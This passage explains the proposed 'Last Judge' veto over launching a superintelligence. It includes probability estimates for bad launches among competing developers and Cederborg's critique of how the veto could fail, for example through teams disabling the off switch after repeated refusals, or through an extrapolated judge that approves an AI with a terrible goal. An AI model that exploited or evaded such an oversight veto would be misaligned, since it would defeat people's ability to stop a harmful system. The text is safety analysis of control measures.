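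The programmers might still get it wrong, so Yudkowsky suggested they could appoint a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the future the system was going to bring about and answer yes or no. The judge couldn't edit the future or ask for a different one. Yudkowsky didn't commit to the idea, and thought a better theory might show whether a judge was needed.

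Yudkowsky's main doubt was whether "the past" should "have a veto over the future". An American of 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might be horrified by its films, among other things, and even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought something about a much better future was certain to shock people today, so a judge might reject a good outcome because it was unfamiliar. Choosing someone tolerant would make that less likely, but a very tolerant judge might also approve something terrible. If he wrote down ten of the moral dilemmas a judge might face, he expected to get some of them wrong.

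How much a Last Judge helps with the curse depends on how many developers have one. In one example, there are five developers, a launch is worth −1, and the judges are wrong as often as the developers are.

| Arrangement | Launch worth −1 goes ahead | Launch worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| No judges | 58% | under 0.1% |
| One developer has a judge | 51% | under 0.1% |
| Each developer has its own judge | 12% | 0.2% |
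| All must satisfy the same judge | 9% | 16% |

One conscientious developer that appoints a judge does little for the world's safety if the other four don't. Giving each developer its own judge stops bad launches almost as well as a shared judge does, and it rarely stops a good launch altogether, because another developer's judge may approve it. The protection against bad launches is largely lost if a developer can keep submitting designs. A team that submitted five equally bad designs would get at least one approved 58 per cent of the time, if the judge's errors were independent.

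The most detailed criticism concerns a variant in which the veto belongs to an *extrapolated* person, meaning a computed version of somebody who knows and understands much more than they do. Cederborg (2023), in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, gives three simple ways in which it could fail:

- The off switch might not work. If the team launched only because it trusted the switch, the safeguard would have caused the disaster.
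- Reckless people who were sure they had chosen the right goal might remove it.
- Sensible people might disable it after it had refused several times. They could reasonably suspect a malfunction, and they might fear that a rival was about to launch something worse.

The last of these combines rivalry with the unilateralist's curse. The developers have the best evidence they could hope for that their system is bad, but a race gives them a reason to explain it away.

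Cederborg's main argument is that the veto could fail even if it worked as its designers intended. Suppose they want to extrapolate a man called Steve, but subtly misunderstand what a human mind is. The result is a very intelligent being based on Steve's brain that isn't really Steve. It understands the mistake and sees that the AI has a terrible goal. But it knows it isn't human and feels it has no right to interfere with a human decision, so it approves the launch. Neither Steve nor the AI objects, because Steve can't see what is wrong with the goal and the AI has no reason to regard its own goal as a mistake.

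The example is far-fetched, but the weakness is more general, because the same people design the goal and the judge and can build the same hidden error into both. If the errors of developer and judge are perfectly correlated, the judge adds nothing, and the chance that at least one of five developers launches rises from 12 per cent back to 58. A judge from outside the project who didn't share its assumptions would be more useful, as would an ordinary human judge who could be interviewed beforehand.

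Cederborg doesn't oppose the idea of a veto. He compares it to a seatbelt, which makes a sensible driver safer but is dangerous for one who believes it prevents all injuries. He concludes that people still need to work out what a superintelligence should aim at before anyone builds one, because no judge can be relied on to notice if they get it wrong.
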